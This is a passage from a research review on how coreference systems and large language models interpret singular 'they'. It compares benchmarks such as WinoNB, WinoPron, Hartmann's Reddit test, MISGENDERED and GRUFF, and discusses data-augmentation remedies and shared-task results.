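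SpanBERT's results are harder to reconcile with the training-text explanation. It was trained on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT but got less than half as many singular personal sentences right. Baumler and Rudinger suggest that SpanBERT may have fitted OntoNotes more closely and lost some of its ability to handle singular "they". Joshi and colleagues do report a higher OntoNotes F1 score for the large version of SpanBERT (79.6%) than for the large version of the BERT system (76.9%). But SpanBERT was also pretrained on a different task, which could explain both its higher OntoNotes score and its lower accuracy on singular "they". Testing both models at several points during their training on OntoNotes would show whether their accuracy on singular "they" fell.

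The singular scores may also overstate the difference between BERT and SpanBERT. The two have the same average across singular and plural sentences, because SpanBERT's higher score on the plural sentences offset its lower score on the singular ones. They may differ mainly in how often they link "they" to one person, rather than in how accurately they identify when to do so. Exposure to singular "they" could plausibly make a model use that reading more often without teaching it when the reading is right.

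All these comparisons are between finished systems that differ in several ways. A better test would train the same system with and without extra examples of singular "they". Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) did this for grammar correction in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*. They first tested three correction programs on sentences they had rewritten with singular "they". The programs scored 6.2 to 9.5 percentage points lower than on the originals. Such programs may, for example, change "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists".

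Lund and colleagues suspected that the programs had been trained on too few examples of singular "they" compared with plural "they". They took training sentences with "he" or "she", used Hugging Face's coreference software to check that the pronoun referred to a single person, and changed it to "they". The software could make this check because the sentences still contained "he" or "she". Further training on 50,000 of the new sentences reduced the bias with little effect on overall quality.

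This is stronger evidence that training examples matter than any comparison among the five coreference systems. But a grammar program can succeed by leaving "they" unchanged, while a coreference system has to decide whether the pronoun means Riley or the paramedics. Extra examples might only make the coreference system choose Riley more often in both kinds of sentence.

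## Tests of singular "they" from 2023 to 2026

After 2022, researchers increasingly tested large language models (LLMs), general-purpose programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Researchers can ask an LLM directly what "they" means, but most of the new tests did not measure whether a model treats "they" as one person or a group. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) came closest to WinoNB's question, with a test on comments from the discussion website Reddit.

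### WinoPron: two individuals

Gautam and colleagues built WinoPron in 2024 to fix weaknesses in the Winogender schemas. Only four of Winogender's 120 templates had an object pronoun such as "him" or "them", and 17% needed different wording for "they" because of verbs such as "was". WinoPron has 360 templates, divided equally among subject, object and possessive pronouns. Each template works with "he", "she", "they" and the neopronoun "xe", for a total of 1,440 sentences. One pair of templates begins "The counselor informed the patient that their" and continues with either "qualifications were in psychology" or "insurance fully covered the cost of the session".

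Two specialized coreference systems, LingMess and CAW-coref, did well with "he" and "she" but got only about half of the sentences with "they" right, roughly what guessing would achieve. The larger versions of FLAN-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, handled "they" much better. The best two scored about 89% overall, without a large difference between pronouns.

The pair scores were much lower. The best model, the second-largest FLAN-T5, resolved both sentences correctly in only 51.4% of pairs, counting all four pronouns, while guessing would give 25%. The 51.4% is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy on single sentences, which averages 88.5% across the three types of pronoun. At that accuracy, about 77% of pairs would be fully correct even if every mistake fell in a different pair. Gautam and colleagues used several prompts with FLAN-T5, so the pair score may require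 correct answers to more than one of them.

Like Winogender's, WinoPron's sentences mention only individuals, so they do not test whether a model takes "they" to mean one person or a group. Gautam and colleagues also discarded or rewrote drafts in which "they" could mean both people together. If an advisor and a student meet to discuss "their future", for example, the future might belong to both. A model could therefore do well on WinoPron and still choose the paramedics over Riley in WinoNB.

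### Hartmann's Reddit test

Hartmann's test does include groups. It consists of 174 Reddit comments posted between 2013 and 2022, each with one form of "they" to classify as plural, generic singular or specific singular. The last category covers any particular person, named or not. In a practice example, someone complains about "seeing them post on social media but not reply to their personal email". Here "them" refers to one person, because an earlier comment in the discussion mentions "an artist", though without that comment a reader might think of a band.

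Hartmann chose the comments so that the three categories were about equally common, and decided the correct label for each. A colleague's labels agreed closely with Hartmann's (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The 73 human participants were women aged 20 to 27, a group that Hartmann expected to be especially familiar with singular "they". Seven were local students who had done well in linguistics classes, and the others were crowdworkers. Each person labeled 48 comments. Hartmann also tested more than 40 combinations of model and prompt on the whole set of comments. Hartmann gave the people and the models the same 250-word explanation of the three categories.

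| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best person (a local student) | 95.7% |
| Best model (Kimi K3, with web search) | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of 48 people | 86.2% |
| Average of 20 selected people | 78.5% |

The majority vote combines the local students with the crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English. To select the 20 people, Hartmann excluded anyone who scored below chance on comments that required context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. This method was meant to imitate a researcher choosing good assistants, but it did not produce the strongest human group. The seven local students averaged 80.8%, and only two of them were among the 20.

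Kimi K3 clearly did better than most of the participants. Its score may be slightly too high, because Hartmann picked the best of many configurations using the same comments that produced the score. The best person's lead is also uncertain because it comes from one set of 48 comments, though those comments seem to have been harder than average for the models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the models on them, with 89.9%.

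Kimi K3 made no mistakes on plural "they" but did significantly worse on specific singular "they" (p = 0.038). The selected people did about equally well on both. Even so, Kimi K3 was not significantly worse than the selected people on specific singular "they", allowing for a margin of two percentage points. Hartmann's statistical tests mostly compared overall scores for people and for repeated runs of a model, so they are better evidence that Kimi K3's weakness persists from run to run than that it would be equally large on a new set of comments.

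People had the most trouble with generic "they", partly because of the instructions. Hartmann had told participants to label "they" as plural when it referred to "everyone" or "no one", but many chose "generic". That answer was reasonable because the instructions also described statements about all members of a group as generic. Accepting it would raise the selected people's average only from 78.5% to 79.7%, so it explains little of the gap between their score and Kimi K3's.

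The overall score depends on the categories being balanced, because plural "they" is by far the most common use in ordinary Reddit comments. Hartmann estimated that at natural frequencies Kimi K3 would score 98.6% and the selected people 92.3%. A model can therefore be almost perfect on everyday text while making most of its mistakes on references to the people this report covers.

Even the separate result for specific singular "they" does not show how well a model handles references to nonbinary people. Hartmann's category combines people whose gender the reader does not know, as in "our lawyer and their trainees", with nonbinary people such as the philosopher Judith Butler. If a model had trouble with "they" only for named people, as some English speakers do, good results on sentences like the lawyer example could hide it. WinoNB avoids this by using names.

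Hartmann also removed comments that were ambiguous even in context. This was necessary for a test with one correct answer, but a model working on real text has to detect such ambiguity. Hartmann cites a 2025 study by Shore and colleagues in which models could detect ambiguity when asked to, but tended to pick a referent anyway when asked whom an ambiguous pronoun referred to.

More context did not always help. In one set of runs, GPT-5 could open the Reddit discussion around a comment. It was right about 94% of the comments for which it did not open the discussion and 84% of those for which it did. The model may have looked up the harder comments, which would explain part of the difference. But on the comments that Hartmann considered dependent on context, GPT-5 also did better in the run without access to the discussions than in the two runs with it.

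Hartmann's test also differs from WinoNB in asking for a category rather than an antecedent, so a model could correctly answer "singular" while linking "they" to the wrong person. Another difference is that Hartmann's prompt explained that "they" can refer to one specific person. The coreference systems of 2022 were not given this explanation, and neither is a model that is summarizing or translating a text.

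Translation into French gives some idea of whether a model treats "they" as singular without asking it to classify the pronoun, because French has different pronouns for one person and for several. In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) had language models translate English sentences in which "they" referred to one person, identified by occupation. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, almost always chose a plural French pronoun. An even smaller one, Gemma2-2B, did so more than 80% of the time when "they" came long after the occupation. In shorter passages, instructions about grammar sometimes produced a singular pronoun, but it was the masculine "il" or the feminine "elle". Adding an ethical instruction made the gender-neutral "iel" more common.

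These sentences contain no competing group that "they" could refer to, so they are easier than WinoNB's in one respect, but the models still chose the plural. All three models were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the result may not apply to those.

### Producing "they"

Other researchers tested whether a model uses the right pronoun for someone. This matters to people who use "they", but it is a different skill from understanding the word. A model that has just read that Riley uses "they" can copy the pronoun without determining whether it is singular or plural.

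In MISGENDERED, a 2023 test by Hossain, Dev and Singh, each item states a person's pronouns and then has a gap to fill, as in "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to" followed by a blank. Models of the time chose the correct pronoun in about 31.0% of the items for "they", compared with 75.9% for "he" and "she".

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models on MISGENDERED+, an extended version of MISGENDERED. The table shows each model's accuracy without worked examples in the prompt. For "they", it also shows accuracy with examples.

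| Model | "He", no examples | "They", no examples | "They", with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 99.7% |

Three of the five models scored above 94% on "they" without examples. DeepSeek-V3's low score had little to do with "they", since it did even worse with "he" and scored almost perfectly when given examples. It may have misinterpreted the task. Only Qwen-Turbo did noticeably worse with "they" than with "he".

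Tang and colleagues also gave the models sentences with a name and a pronoun and asked for the person's likely gender. This task requires some understanding of the pronoun, but the paper does not report a separate result for "they". Neither part of MISGENDERED+ makes a model choose between a person and a group.

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models still use the right pronoun for someone after a text mentions another person. The texts introduced an accountant with one pronoun and sometimes a taxpayer with another, then left a gap for the accountant's pronoun. Across 37 versions of language models from before the current generation, adding one sentence about the taxpayer lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who checked a sample each got 99.8% right.

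The models did significantly worse with "they" than with "he" or "she", even when the text mentioned only the accountant. Several did better with "xe" than with "they". The large version of BERT, for instance, correctly reused "xe" 78% of the time and "they" 60%. This may be because "xe", unlike "they", has no common plural use, but the experiment did not test this.

Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, ran a similar test on seven models in German, using the pronouns "er" (he) and "sie" (she) and the neopronouns "xier" and "en". The models almost never chose a neopronoun unless the text had already used one for that person. When it had, the models could often repeat it, but they again made many errors when the text also mentioned other people. Across all the texts that introduced a pronoun, average accuracy was 66.5% for "er", 63.2% for "sie", 66.7% for "xier" and 23.5% for "en".

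The difference between "xier" and "en" shows that a model's success with one gender-neutral pronoun may not extend to another. Unlike "they", neither word can also refer to a group, so GRUFF cannot test that ambiguity. Mewes and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models with the extensive further training that chatbots receive, so their figures are a poor guide to how today's chatbots perform.

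### Teaching a system new pronouns

More examples might improve the low scores for "en" and, in some models, "they". Van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024) tried this with a coreference system in *Transforming Dutch*. Nonbinary Dutch speakers use "hen" or "die" as a singular personal pronoun. In older uses, "hen" can mean "them" for a group, and "die" usually means "that" or "who". The system learned coreference from a million-word collection in which neither word was used as a pronoun for one nonbinary person.

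The researchers compared two remedies. In counterfactual data augmentation, they replaced the third-person singular pronouns with "hen" in half of the training documents and "die" in the other half. In delexicalization, they replaced the pronouns with labels such as "subject" and "object", hoping the system would learn to rely on a pronoun's role in the sentence. They then trained the existing system further on each set. The table shows the percentage of pronouns for which the system found at least one correct antecedent.

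| System | "Hij" (he) | "Zij" (she) | "Hen" | "Die" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% |
| After augmentation | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| After delexicalization | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% |

Augmentation almost eliminated the gap, but delexicalization did not help. In a smaller experiment, just seven altered documents, three or four for each pronoun, raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points for "hen" and 12.7 for "die". Like the experiment on grammar correction, these results support the training-text explanation, but they measure coreference directly.

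The method may not work as well for "they". Nonbinary "hen" takes a singular verb in Dutch, which often shows that it means one person, whereas English "they" takes a plural verb even when it means one person. Van Boven and colleagues also counted only singular pronouns in the scores above, so those scores don't measure whether the system had begun to mistakenly link plural "hen" to individuals. The system's F1 score on the unaltered test documents fell by only 0.58 points, which suggests that any such errors were limited.

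The grammar program that Lund and colleagues retrained provides some evidence for English. A linguist reviewed its corrections to 195 sentences with singular "they" and counted the sentences in which it made the person plural, changed the pronoun to "he" or "she", or changed "themself" to "themselves". The extra training examples reduced the count from 32 to 8. A version that also trained on sentences with "he" and "she" swapped had 7. Lund and colleagues did not test whether the program had become worse at correcting plural "they".

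### Specialized systems and WinoNB today

Such repairs still mattered in 2026 because general language models had not replaced specialized coreference systems. Researchers compare the two in an annual coreference contest. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report that the best specialized system had an average F1 score of 75.84% across 22 datasets in 17 languages, while the best LLM had 62.96%.

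The organizers warned against concluding that LLMs were unsuited to the task, because the winning team had refined its system over several years, while the LLM teams had only a few months. The difference was also much smaller in English. On one of the two English collections, the winning system scored 76.1% and the best LLM 73.6%. On the other, a collection of literature, an LLM scored higher, 84.0% to 81.8%.

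A year later, the LLMs had nearly caught up overall. The best specialized system scored 77.11%, according to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026). Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, reached 74.32% by training Google's Gemma 3 further for coreference.

Speed is another reason to keep using specialized systems. Hartmann cites a team from the 2025 contest whose conventional system processed the data in 16 minutes, while its LLM took about a day and a half. Someone who needs to analyze millions of documents might choose the conventional system for that reason alone.

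Like other F1 scores, the contest results do not show whether the leading systems still read singular "they" as plural. Running WinoNB on them would test this directly, but as of November 2026, no published study appears to have run it on either the newer specialized systems or current LLMs. Lund, van Boven, Mewes and their colleagues all cite WinoNB, but none ran it.

A new run would also be harder to interpret than the original. WinoNB's sentences and answers have been public since 2022, so they may be in newer models' training data. A model could then answer correctly about Riley and the paramedics partly from memory. New sentences built in the same way would reduce that risk.
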